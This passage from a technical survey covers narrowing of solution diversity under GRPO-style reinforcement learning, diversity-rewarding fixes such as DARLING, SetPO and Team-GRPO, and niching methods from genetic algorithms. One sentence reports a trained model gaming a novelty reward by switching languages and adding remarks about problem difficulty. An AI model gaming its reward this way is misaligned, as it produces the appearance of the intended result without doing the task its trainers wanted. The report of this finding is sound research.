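In one Countdown problem, the goal is to make 18 from 3, 6 and 9. Both 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 / 3 are correct, and they count as different modes.

The team trained three small models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters for eight passes over the training problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and five random seeds. They compared the PCMD of the largest model, Qwen2.5-3B, before and after training with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL on each task, and it fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The sharpest drop was in the Python task, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO.

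A loss of accuracy cannot explain this, because PCMD is calculated only from correct answers. The share of correct responses also rose in all 15 model-task combinations under Dr. GRPO. The number of modes beyond the first correct one in eight attempts fell by 98–99% in the smallest model and by 42–72% in the larger two.

More computation did not help much either. The smallest model's mean PCMD was 0.004. It rose to only 0.013 with 12 training passes instead of eight, and to only 0.008 with groups of 24 rollouts instead of 16. Drift alone should weaken as groups grow, so the small gain from larger groups fits a systematic push better, though a 50% increase in group size is a weak test when almost no variety is left. Sampling the trained model at higher temperatures, which flattens its next-token probabilities, also failed to bring back the lost modes.

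A KL penalty had mixed effects. In PantryPlan, the smallest model had a PCMD (a measure of variety) of 0.91 before training. The strongest penalty preserved that variety, with a pass@8 of 83%. In MathIR, the same penalty left pass@8 at 21%.

### How concentrated are frontier models?

The same team gave the three easier levels to seven commercial and open-weight frontier models and collected eight answers per problem. The effective number of modes, averaged over the tasks and levels that allowed a comparison, ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The frontier models solved 99% of the problems after the team corrected for formatting, with a mean PCMD of 0.23. The most varied model under two billion parameters solved 27% but had a PCMD of 0.57.

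GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, got all 1,024 of its answers to the third-level colouring problems right, but eight attempts at a problem gave 1.16 different colourings on average. Two correct answers to the same problem matched 95% of the time. If the answers were spread evenly over the valid colourings, they would match about 19% of the time.

Repeated sampling recovered only part of the missing variety. The team drew 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol on each of 32 problems per task and level. At the easiest level, the model found an average of 2.5 colourings out of about six, and 3.8 lists of divisors out of about 222. At the third level, it found only 1.3 lists of divisors out of 355. A mode with a 1% share would appear in 512 draws more than 99% of the time, so each missing mode must usually be much rarer than that.

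These results don't show that RLVR caused the concentration in frontier models, because there is no comparison with the same models before RLVR. The models also give only an answer, without an explanation, so two attempts that reach the same colouring by different reasoning count as one mode. Their reasoning could therefore be more varied than these figures suggest.

The wording of a problem also affects how varied the answers are. When the team removed hints about the order of operations from the second- and third-level MathIR problems, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained about 0.9 more modes on average. Different models also tend to settle on different answers. For all 21 pairs of models, four answers from each gave more modes than the average of eight answers from either one alone.

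### When the wrong strategy wins

Narrowing does the most harm when the strategy favored in training is less accurate on other problems. Nguyen and colleagues found such a case in the Qwen2.5-Math models, which solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems at the start, while code was more accurate on Minerva, a separate benchmark. As training continued, the models gradually shifted to using mostly ordinary language on Minerva, and their performance fell on the problems they had been solving with code.

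With GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on Minerva still rose, from 16.8% to 24.0%, but its pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. Measuring only pass@1 would have missed that decline.

The softmax model with separate parameters cannot produce this spread from one set of problems to another. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to "negative interference". To a first approximation, training on one solution changes the log-probability of another by the learning rate times the advantage times the dot product of the two solutions' gradients. If that product is negative, reinforcing a correct solution to one problem makes a correct solution to another less likely. Across pairs of checkpoints from the same run, they found that stronger negative interference went with larger falls in pass@128.

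### Does training expand what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the debate over what such falls mean with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions across several model families, algorithms and benchmarks, using pass@k at large k to estimate which problems each model could solve at all. They concluded that every reasoning path in the trained models was already present in the base models, and that RLVR made good paths more likely but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

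Most later measurements also show the narrower range. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models on four benchmarks. GRPO raised pass@1 in all twelve cases but lowered pass@k at large k in ten.

In a June 2026 reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that pass@k falls at large k but deny that this shows an absence of new abilities. Their argument starts from the slope of the pass@k formula, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, which measures how much pass@k rises with a small increase in p, the probability that a single rollout succeeds. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the natural estimate of p is 1/8, which puts pass@256 within about 10⁻¹⁵ of its maximum. Further training on that problem can add almost nothing to pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on a few favoured solutions and make other problems harder to solve. Chen and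 colleagues call this overtraining.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes over the data), with eight rollouts per problem. The share of training problems with seven or eight successes rose from 16% to 64%, so more of the rollouts went to problems the model could already solve. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

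Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, because when every rollout fails, every advantage is zero. They instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which lowers its probability and leaves more for other answers.

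This is good evidence that a falling total can conceal real gains, but weaker evidence that the gains are new abilities. A base model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues analyse sampling noise separately, but no finite run of failures can show that the base model gave a solution zero probability, so pass@k cannot show that an ability is new in that strict sense. RLVR does sometimes produce new abilities in the practical sense that a user with 256 attempts can now expect to solve a problem that was previously out of reach.

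The gains are also modest so far. Chen and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method that skips problems once further practice on them can add little to pass@k. Models trained this way matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. All the experiments used one training set and models of about seven billion parameters.

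Results from d'Aliberti and colleagues on ordinary mathematics fit the overtraining account. On problems from the AMC, an American mathematics contest, Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 from 87.5% to 76.7%. MaxRL, which puts more weight on problems the model rarely solves, lowered it only to 85.0%, though this result comes from a single training run.

A model can also acquire solutions from outside. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near the limit of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model learned. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' claim about RLVR alone, because a teacher supplied the new reasoning.

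## Fitness sharing: splitting reward among similar solutions

A basic genetic algorithm gives every copy of a good solution full credit. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* points out that GRPO likewise gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage. Fitness sharing makes similar solutions split the credit. Sareni and Krähenbühl trace the idea to John Holland and its standard form to Goldberg and Richardson's 1987 paper, *Genetic Algorithms with Sharing for Multimodal Function Optimization*.

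### Dividing fitness by the niche count

The method divides each candidate's fitness Fᵢ by a niche count mᵢ, which measures roughly how many similar candidates the population contains:

Fᵢ′ = Fᵢ / mᵢ, with mᵢ = Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ).

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between candidates i and j, and the sum includes candidate i itself. The usual sharing function is triangular: sh(d) = 1 − d/σ if d is smaller than the niche radius σ, and 0 otherwise. An identical copy adds 1 to the sum, a candidate halfway to the edge of the niche adds one half, and a candidate outside the niche adds nothing. The algorithm then selects parents by shared fitness.

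After one generation in the parcel example, only load 01100 contained the needed parcel C. In the table, the distance between two loads is the number of digits that differ, and σ is 4.

| Load | Fitness | Niche count | Shared fitness | Chance per draw without sharing | Chance per draw with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01011 | 14 | 1.75 | 8.0 | 27% | 24% |
| 10010 | 13 | 1.75 | 7.4 | 25% | 23% |
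| 01100 | 13 | 1.25 | 10.4 | 25% | 32% |
| 10001 | 12 | 1.75 | 6.9 | 23% | 21% |

Load 01100 differs most from the others, so it keeps the largest share of its fitness. The chance that four draws all miss it falls from 32% to 22%. If σ were 2, no two of these loads would count as neighbours, so sharing would have no effect.

Over many generations, sharing distributes candidates among peaks in proportion to the peaks' heights. For example, suppose 100 candidates each sit on one of two distant peaks, with heights 1 and 0.5. Each of the n₁ candidates on the taller peak has a shared fitness of 1/n₁, and each of the n₂ on the lower peak has 0.5/n₂. Neither group has an advantage when these values are equal, which happens with about 67 candidates on the taller peak and 33 on the lower. Gan and Warwick, in *A Variable Radius Niching Technique for Speciation in Genetic Algorithms*, describe this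 proportional distribution as the basic aim of sharing.

Sharing also restores this balance when it is disturbed. If 90 candidates are on the taller peak and 10 are on the lower one, each has a shared fitness of 0.011 on the taller peak and 0.05 on the lower. The shared fitnesses on a peak always add up to its height, so fitness-proportional selection gives expected numbers of 67 and 33 in the next generation from any starting split, as long as each peak has at least one candidate. Without sharing, the ratio of candidates on the taller peak to those on the lower would double every generation.

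Niches can also overlap. Horn (1997), in *The Nature of Niching*, analysed two overlapping niches and found that a stable mixture survives even under severe selection, though its hold weakens as the overlap and the difference in fitness grow. The formula shows where the lower peak dies out. If each candidate on one peak adds s to the niche count of each candidate on the other, the balance requires

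1 / (n₁ + s n₂) = 0.5 / (n₂ + s n₁).

At s = 0.25, about 22 of the 100 candidates remain on the lower peak, and at s = 0.5 or more, none do. A solution half as good as another therefore survives only if the sharing function assigns the two a similarity below 0.5.

### Scaling, drift and cost

Sharing also has the niche-radius problem, since the user must guess one σ for all the peaks. Gan and Warwick quote a rule that sets σ to 1/(2m) for m peaks on a line of length 1. For five peaks, this gives the 0.1 that Sareni and Krähenbühl used, but the user must know how many peaks there are.

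Sharing also weakens the pull towards the top of a peak. A candidate partway down the slope may have fewer neighbours than one at a crowded summit, and so a higher shared fitness. The common remedy is to raise fitness to some power before dividing by the niche count. This sharpens the peaks, but it also shrinks the lower peak's share until chance can remove it. For the two peaks above, with 100 independent draws per generation:

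| Power | Expected numbers on the two peaks | Chance that the lower peak is lost in one generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 and 33 | Negligible |
| 2 | 80 and 20 | Negligible |
| 4 | 94 and 6 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 99.6 and 0.4 | 68% |

Even when fitness is raised to the fourth power, the population has a 37% chance of losing the lower peak within 200 generations. Sharing with scaling therefore needs a larger population than the number of peaks suggests, as *A dilemma for fitness sharing with a scaling function* (1995) explains. The paper's experiments confirm that changing the power gradually during a run improves results.

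Selecting parents less randomly also reduces drift. Sareni and Krähenbühl compared three selection schemes and got the best results from stochastic universal selection, which gives each candidate its expected number of offspring, rounded up or down. The other two schemes lost peaks with only 30 candidates and 30 generations.

Critics of fitness sharing object that computing niche counts requires comparing every pair of candidates. Horn replies that sharing takes little computation and that its performance declines gradually as the user knows less about where the niches are. In many engineering problems, scoring a candidate takes far longer than comparing it with others. This is less true of reasoning models, where a verifier can check an answer almost instantly but comparing strategies may require another language model.

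*LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties* (2026) also uses fitness sharing directly in a search run by a language model. The model writes test functions for optimisation algorithms, and functions with similar landscapes share fitness. With sharing, each function's nearest neighbour was typically further away, especially when the model was OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The experiment measured distance with the same landscape features that determined the sharing, so the result shows that sharing works as intended, but not that the functions differ in other ways.

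### Uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning

The closest counterpart in training is uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in January 2026. For each problem, it samples eight rollouts and uses a larger model to group them by high-level strategy. It then multiplies each rollout's GRPO advantage by 1/f^α, where f is the number of rollouts in its strategy group. The exponent α ranges from 0, which gives plain GRPO, to 1. At α = 1, the rule is fitness sharing with an all-or-nothing sharing function, applied to the advantage instead of the fitness.

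Suppose five rollouts solve a problem with strategy A, one solves it with strategy B, and two try a third strategy and fail. The table compares plain GRPO with two versions of sharing. Hu and colleagues' rule applies the weight after GRPO has subtracted the group mean (centring) and divided by the standard deviation. The other version copies fitness sharing literally, dividing the reward by f before those two steps.

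| | Plain GRPO | Advantage divided by f | Reward divided by f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five A rollouts | +0.58 | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| The B rollout | +0.58 | +0.58 | +2.54 |
| Each wrong rollout | −1.73 | −0.87 | −0.85 |
| All A rollouts together | +2.89 | +0.58 | −0.85 |

Strategy A receives five times the total push of B under plain GRPO, and the same total as B under Hu and colleagues' rule. Dividing the reward first discourages A, even though every A rollout is correct, because each one's shared reward of 0.2 is below the group mean of 0.25.

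Hu and colleagues' rule also divides the penalties. If seven of eight rollouts make the same mistake and one succeeds, the total penalty for the mistake falls from 2.65 to 0.38. The judge groups correct and incorrect rollouts together, which adds another distortion. If the two wrong rollouts in the table had failed while trying strategy A, f would be 7 for that strategy. Each failure would then receive only −0.25, and A's correct rollouts would receive less in total than B's. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) takes the opposite approach and gives the greatest penalty to a wrong line of reasoning that many rollouts share, so that the model doesn't settle into a consistent error.

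Hu and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters, with judges of 32 or 72 billion. They summarise the results by AUC@K, which is essentially the average of pass@k over all k from 1 to K. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME (an American mathematics contest), the text-only mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, olympiad physics and medical diagnosis:

| Benchmark | AUC@64: untrained / GRPO / uniqueness-aware | AUC@256: untrained / GRPO / uniqueness-aware |
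|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.131 / 0.116 / 0.160 | 0.302 / 0.273 / 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.112 / 0.112 / 0.138 | 0.291 / 0.273 / 0.291 |
| Physics | 0.212 / 0.228 / 0.236 | 0.322 / 0.304 / 0.347 |
| Medicine | 0.555 / 0.560 / 0.564 | 0.682 / 0.686 / 0.690 |

Uniqueness-aware training beat GRPO in every case, but its lead over the untrained model was often small. On AIME, its AUC@256 gain of 0.033 corresponds to about two of the 60 problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam it had no lead. The Qwen3-8B experiments also included two other methods meant to preserve exploration. Uniqueness-aware training had the highest AUC@64 on Humanity's Last Exam, at 0.217, compared with 0.205 for the better of those two and 0.190 for GRPO. AUC@K gives almost no weight to single-attempt accuracy, since pass@1 makes up about 0.2% of AUC@256.

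The hand check against human solutions gives more direct evidence of variety. In 32 attempts at each of 20 AIME problems, the trained Qwen2.5 model used more of the known methods than the untrained one on four problems and equally many on the other sixteen. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the untrained model found two. Even if wins and losses were equally likely, four wins and no losses would happen one time in sixteen. The check also didn't include a model trained with plain GRPO, so it can't separate the effect of the weight from that of training in general.

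### Other rewards for differing from the group

Several methods include a diversity term in the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, which multiplies each response's quality by the share of other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. A trained classifier determines whether two responses are equivalent. For mathematics, the team trained it on pairs of solutions that a 70-billion-parameter model had labelled.

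On four sets of competition problems, DARLING raised average pass@1 above GRPO's by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The gains in pass@128 were larger, at 7.6 and 10.2 points. NoveltyBench counts how many of ten answers to an open-ended prompt differ in meaning. On this benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.28 different answers before training with either method, 2.08 after training with GRPO, and 5.49 after training with DARLING.

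The result depends on how difference between responses is measured. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that no other response contained, the model learned to earn the bonus by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. The 4-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 on mathematics fell to 22.5%, below the 23.4% achieved with plain GRPO.

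*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits each rollout with what it adds to the group's variety. The method computes m, each rollout's average similarity to the others, and scores the group by the mean of −log(1 + m). A rollout's credit is the group's score minus the score the group would have without it. SetPO adds a multiple of this credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Wrong rollouts can earn the credit too, so the multiple has to be small enough for correctness to matter more.

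Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.8% pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks with SetPO, against 47.2% with GRPO alone. On Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter model found at least two different correct answers for 415 problems, up from 351. The average number of different answers across those problems rose from 2.3 to 3.5.

### Why subtracting the group mean distorts a diversity reward

GRPO subtracts the group mean from DARLING's reward, while SetPO adds its credit after the subtraction. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) proves that this order matters.

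If each rollout's reward depends only on that rollout, a rollout can't affect its groupmates' rewards, so subtracting their mean reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update. A diversity reward breaks this condition, because a rollout that differs from its groupmates raises their bonuses as well as its own. Their mean reward rises, and subtracting it penalizes the rollout for increasing the others' rewards.

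Gao and colleagues show that the average GRPO update follows a rollout's own reward minus 1/(K − 1) times its total effect on its groupmates' rewards, where K is the group size. To increase the group's average reward, the update would have to give that effect a weight of +1. GRPO therefore trains each rollout to beat the others in a zero-sum tournament. Gao and colleagues compare this to natural selection in a small population, which can favour spite because an individual gains relative to its rivals by harming them.

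The loss is easy to calculate for a pairwise bonus, such as the average distance to the other rollouts. By being different, a rollout gains one unit for itself and gives one unit in total to its groupmates, so the correct update counts the bonus twice. GRPO counts it 1 − 1/(K − 1) times. The fraction that survives is

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)).

| Group size K | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
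| Share of the bonus that GRPO keeps | 0 | 33% | 43% | 47% | 48% |

With two rollouts, the bonus cancels out of the advantages. Suppose both have a quality of 0.8, and the reward is quality × (1 + 2 × distance). Two very different answers (distance 1) earn 2.4 each, and two identical answers (distance 0) earn 0.8 each. In both cases each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. Larger groups help only up to a point, because the share never reaches one half.

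A designer can compensate for a symmetric bonus by multiplying its coefficient by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), where K is the number of rollouts in a group. This factor is 3 for groups of four. The correction doesn't work for groups of two, and it generally doesn't work for rewards that multiply diversity by quality, because a good answer and a bad one then gain different amounts from the same distance.

### Team-GRPO

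Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, gives rollout k the advantage

Aₖ = R(G) − [K / (K − 1)] R(G without k),

where R is the total reward of a set of rollouts, computed as if that set were the whole group. The second term doesn't depend on rollout k, so it reduces noise without bias. For pairwise rewards, the program only has to delete one row and one column from a table of distances it already has. A reward that needs a judge to read the whole group takes K extra calls to the judge. With two rollouts, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so the method estimates the second term from the remaining rollout and the rest of the batch.

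The team first tested the theory on a choice between four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus equal to the share of groupmates that chose differently. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and read its probabilities directly:

| Training method | Best option | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
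| GRPO, K = 8 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 54% | 29% | 14% | 4% |

All twelve runs for which the theory gave an exact prediction ended within 0.018 of it, adding up the errors over the four options.

GlobalOpinionQA, a harder test, contains survey questions and the answers people gave in different countries. The model answers as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and training rewards it for reproducing the distribution of that country's answers. On unseen questions, the untrained model's squared error was 0.20. With two rollouts per group, GRPO raised the error to 0.49 because the model nearly always gave the majority answer. Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. With eight rollouts per group, GRPO's error was still 0.18, compared with 0.08 for Team-GRPO.

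On NoveltyBench, the team used a reward like DARLING's. Utility is the benchmark's combined score for the quality and novelty of ten answers.

| Model | Different answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

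When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO on pairs answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Raising the diversity coefficient made GRPO's answers on this benchmark less varied, as the theory predicts for pairs. However, GRPO produced the better first answer, so it is still the better choice for a user who wants only one.

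### Which methods the proof covers

The proof applies to any reward that treats a rollout's groupmates symmetrically and then has the group mean subtracted. Gao and colleagues examine a dozen published designs. Besides DARLING, the distorted ones include GAPO, which penalises answers that are common in the group, and DSDR, which rewards correct solutions for unusual meaning and formulas. If every rollout receives the same reward when any of them succeeds, subtracting the mean leaves GRPO with no signal. SetPO avoids the distortion because its leave-one-out credit is the Team-GRPO correction for its own reward.

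The damage from the distortion depends on the reward and the group size. In exact calculations on small sets of answers, GRPO with a quality-times-distance reward reached 83% of Team-GRPO's objective at K = 2 and 96% at K = 8. DARLING's experiments on open-ended prompts used eight rollouts, which helps explain how it could succeed despite the flaw. Its reward also penalizes duplicates more heavily than the one Gao and colleagues tested on NoveltyBench, which still gave an answer identical to all the others its full quality score. Literal fitness sharing, in which all rollouts with the same correct answer split one unit of reward, reached 61% at K = 2 and 100% at K = 4 and K = 8.

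Uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning isn't on Gao and colleagues' list, and the sign reversal doesn't affect it. Hu and colleagues subtract the mean of plain correctness, and one rollout cannot change whether another is correct. They apply the weight afterwards and subtract nothing further. Their weighted advantage therefore behaves like a group-dependent reward used without a baseline, a case that Gao and colleagues' theorem also covers. The update follows each rollout's own weighted advantage and ignores that rollout's effect on the others. A rollout is therefore neither rewarded for lowering its groupmates' scores nor penalized for making their strategy more common.

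Applying the weight after computing the advantages has a different drawback. When every rollout in a group is correct, all the advantages are already zero, so the weight has no effect. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. With groups of two, two different correct strategies always get the same advantages as two copies of one. DARLING can still produce nonzero advantages when every rollout is correct. If seven correct rollouts use strategy A and one uses B, each A rollout gets a reward of 1/7 and the B rollout gets 1, which gives advantages of −0.11 and +0.75.

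Even in mixed groups, the weight may only slow the narrowing. In one example using the softmax model from the previous section, the two correct modes have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, wrong answers count as a single strategy with probability 0.6, and each group has eight rollouts. Without the division by the standard deviation, α = 1 makes the average push that widens the gap between the correct modes 83% weaker, and the push against wrong answers 60% weaker. The gap keeps growing because the rarer mode is absent from 43% of groups, and the weight can't reward a strategy that no rollout used.

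*ExTra* (2026) also applies the novelty term after normalisation, but adds it to the advantage instead of multiplying. The stated reason is that mixing novelty into the raw reward would let the group's mean and variance distort the correctness signal. Only correct rollouts can earn the bonus, which is larger the less a rollout resembles its groupmates and stored earlier responses to the same problem. An added bonus doesn't vanish when every rollout is correct, so it can still favour the rarer strategy on problems the model has already mastered.

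## Local competition and separate subpopulations

Fitness sharing protects rare solutions by changing their scores. Other methods restrict which candidates compete, so that a new candidate replaces only a similar one, or only one from its own subpopulation.

### Replacing a neighbour

De Jong's 1975 dissertation also introduced crowding, in which each new candidate replaces the most similar member of a small random sample of the population. A growing group therefore mostly displaces its own members. The method fails when the sample contains no similar candidate. If the population is split evenly between two peaks and the sample has three members, then one time in eight all three are on the peak that the new candidate is not on, and it replaces one of them.

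Deterministic crowding largely avoids this error by making each child compete with one of its parents, which it usually resembles. The child replaces the parent if it is at least as fit. In the parcel example, cutting the loads 10010 and 01100 after the second digit gives 10100, the best load (fitness 15), and 01010 (fitness 11). Both parents have a fitness of 13, so the best load replaces one of them and the other child is discarded. The remaining loads stay in the population, even though one of them has a fitness of only 12.

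Probabilistic crowding uses the same pairing but picks the winner with probability proportional to fitness. This weaker selection is meant to protect niches with lower fitness. Restricted tournament selection, which Harik proposed in 1995, returns to De Jong's random sample, but a new individual replaces its nearest neighbour in the sample only if it is at least as fit.

Clearing alters fitness scores, but only to remove losing candidates from the competition. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018) describe the procedure in *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism*. The algorithm sorts the population by fitness and declares the fittest candidate a winner. It leaves the winner's fitness unchanged and sets the fitness of every other candidate within a clearing radius σ to zero. It then repeats this step with the next candidate whose fitness is still above zero. A variant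 allows several winners in each niche.

This all-or-nothing rule makes the radius important. Of the four loads 01011, 10010, 01100 and 10001, only 01100 contains the needed parcel C. With σ = 3, the first three each win a niche, and only 10001 drops to zero. The chance that four fitness-proportional draws all miss 01100 falls to 21%, about the same as with fitness sharing. With σ = 4, 01011 clears all the others, including 01100, whereas sharing with the same radius gave 01100 an advantage.

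### TwoMax

Theorists have compared these methods on a simple test function called TwoMax. For a string of n digits, each 0 or 1,

TwoMax(x) = max(number of ones, number of zeros).

With 100 digits, a string with equal numbers of ones and zeros scores 50, while all ones and all zeros both score 100. The task is to find both peaks, which differ in every digit, so a search that has settled on one cannot reach the other by a small mutation. The baseline algorithm keeps a population of μ strings. In each generation it copies a random member, flips each digit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces one of the least fit members with the copy if the copy is at least as good.

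*Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2022) collects the proofs. The table gives each method's probability of finding both peaks within a number of evaluations proportional to μ n log n. A probability of 1 means the method always finds both peaks and its average time is within this limit.

| Method | Chance of finding both peaks | Condition |
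|---|---|---|
| Plain selection | Tends to 0 as n grows | μ much smaller than n/log n |
| No duplicate strings | Tends to 0 | μ much smaller than √n |
| No duplicate fitness values | Tends to 0 | μ at most polynomial in n |
| Deterministic crowding | At least 1 − 2^(−μ+1) | Any μ |
| Probabilistic crowding | Exponentially small | Any μ |
| Restricted tournament, small sample of w | Tends to 0 | μ much smaller than n^(1/w) |
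| Restricted tournament, large sample of w | At least 1 − 2^(−μ′+3), where μ′ is the smaller of μ and log n | w at least 2.5 μ ln n |
| Clearing, one winner per niche | 1 | μ at least n²/4 |
| Fitness sharing between individuals | 1 | μ at least 3 |

Plain selection fails because one slope usually produces a finished solution first, and copies of that solution take over the population before the other slope produces one. Reaching the other solution then requires a mutation that flips all n digits at once, which has probability n⁻ⁿ.

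Removing duplicate strings doesn't prevent the takeover, because the population fills with strings that differ from the finished one by a single digit. Removing exact duplicates from a search over text has the same weakness, since a language model can produce any number of slightly reworded copies. Allowing only one string per fitness value makes strings from the two slopes compete for each value. The slope that finishes first has the advantage, because its strings can easily mutate into lower-scoring ones.

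Deterministic crowding succeeds because strings on one slope cannot displace strings on the other. Each of the μ strings climbs to one peak or the other with equal probability, so the chance that they all end up on the same peak is 2 × 2^(−μ). With ten strings, the chance of finding both peaks is 99.8%.

Probabilistic crowding protects both slopes equally well but barely climbs them. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, prove that even in exponential time it finds strings not much better than random ones. Suppose a string of 100 digits has 70 ones. Mutation turns an average of 0.7 ones into zeros and 0.3 zeros into ones, so the average child has 0.4 fewer ones than its parent. Selection barely corrects this loss, because a child with 71 ones beats its parent only 50.4% of the time and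 one with 69 still wins 49.6% of the time. The string therefore drifts back towards an even mixture of ones and zeros. The usual remedy is to replace each fitness f by α^f before drawing the winner. On TwoMax this works only if α is larger than about 2.7 times the string length, or 272 for 100 digits, and the method then behaves almost like deterministic crowding.

The proof for restricted tournament selection requires a surprisingly large sample, 115 draws with replacement from ten strings of 100 digits. If only one string remains on a slope, a sample of three misses it 73% of the time, and its child then competes with a string from the other slope. A sample of 115 misses it about five times in a million. Without replacement, ten draws are enough because they include every string.

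Clearing and fitness sharing can reach a peak even if every string starts on the other slope. Clearing gives all losers a fitness of zero, so they wander at random and can cross low ground. The proof requires a large population, 2,500 strings when each has 100 digits. If the population is too small, offspring of the winner refill it before any loser has wandered far enough. With fitness sharing, strings near a crowded peak lose so much fitness that the least fit one moves back down the slope and up the other side. Three strings are enough, but with two the method fails more than half the time, which is worse than deterministic crowding.

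### Parallel samples as separate lineages

Without recombination, deterministic crowding amounts to μ independent searches, because each new string competes only with its own parent. Sudholt (2018) calls these searches lineages in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*. A user runs the same kind of algorithm by drawing ten answers from a reasoning model and having the model revise each one separately, keeping a revision only if a verifier scores it at least as highly as the previous version. Repeated sampling is the simplest case, where no answers are revised.

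Parallel sampling therefore prevents takeover, as crowding does. No answer can displace another, however good it is. But the 99.8% success rate on TwoMax also depends on the symmetry of the two slopes. If each lineage ends on the first peak with probability p, the chance of finding both is

1 − p^μ − (1 − p)^μ.

| Chance of ending on the commoner peak | Chance that 10 lineages find both | Lineages needed for 99.8% |
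|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 10 |
| 90% | 65% | 60 |
| 99% | 9.6% | About 620 |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | About 6,200 |

Samples from one model share its biases, which can be so strong that 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol missed most of the known modes in ModeBench. Keeping samples separate preserves whatever variety the model produces, but it can't steer later samples away from answers already given.

Sudholt's survey also includes Balance, a problem in which the score changes over time and part of the string contains traps that are easier to reach than the solution. If the changes are infrequent, each lineage of deterministic crowding probably enters a trap, so even a large population almost certainly needs exponential time. Forbidding duplicate fitness values, which fails on TwoMax, solves Balance efficiently if the population is large enough. Once strings fill every fitness level inside the traps,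 the algorithm rejects further arrivals, and the remaining lineages can reach the solution.

Sudholt concludes that a mechanism that works on one problem may be ineffective on another. The TwoMax table therefore shows how each method behaves when two equally good solutions are far apart and equally easy to find, not how the methods rank in general.

### Islands and the timing of migration

An island model divides a population into subpopulations, called islands, that evolve separately. At intervals, each island sends copies of selected members to its neighbours, which is called migration. The islands may form a ring, where a solution needs several migrations to reach the far side, or a complete network, where it can reach every island in one migration.

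Migration helps when a problem requires several correct choices in succession. Sudholt describes functions called LOLZ, which divide a string into blocks that the search has to complete from left to right. In each block, a run of ones and a run of zeros earn the same score at first, but the score for zeros stops rising at a fixed length. A search that chose zeros is stuck because it would have to change all of them at once. Each search makes the right choice in about half the blocks.

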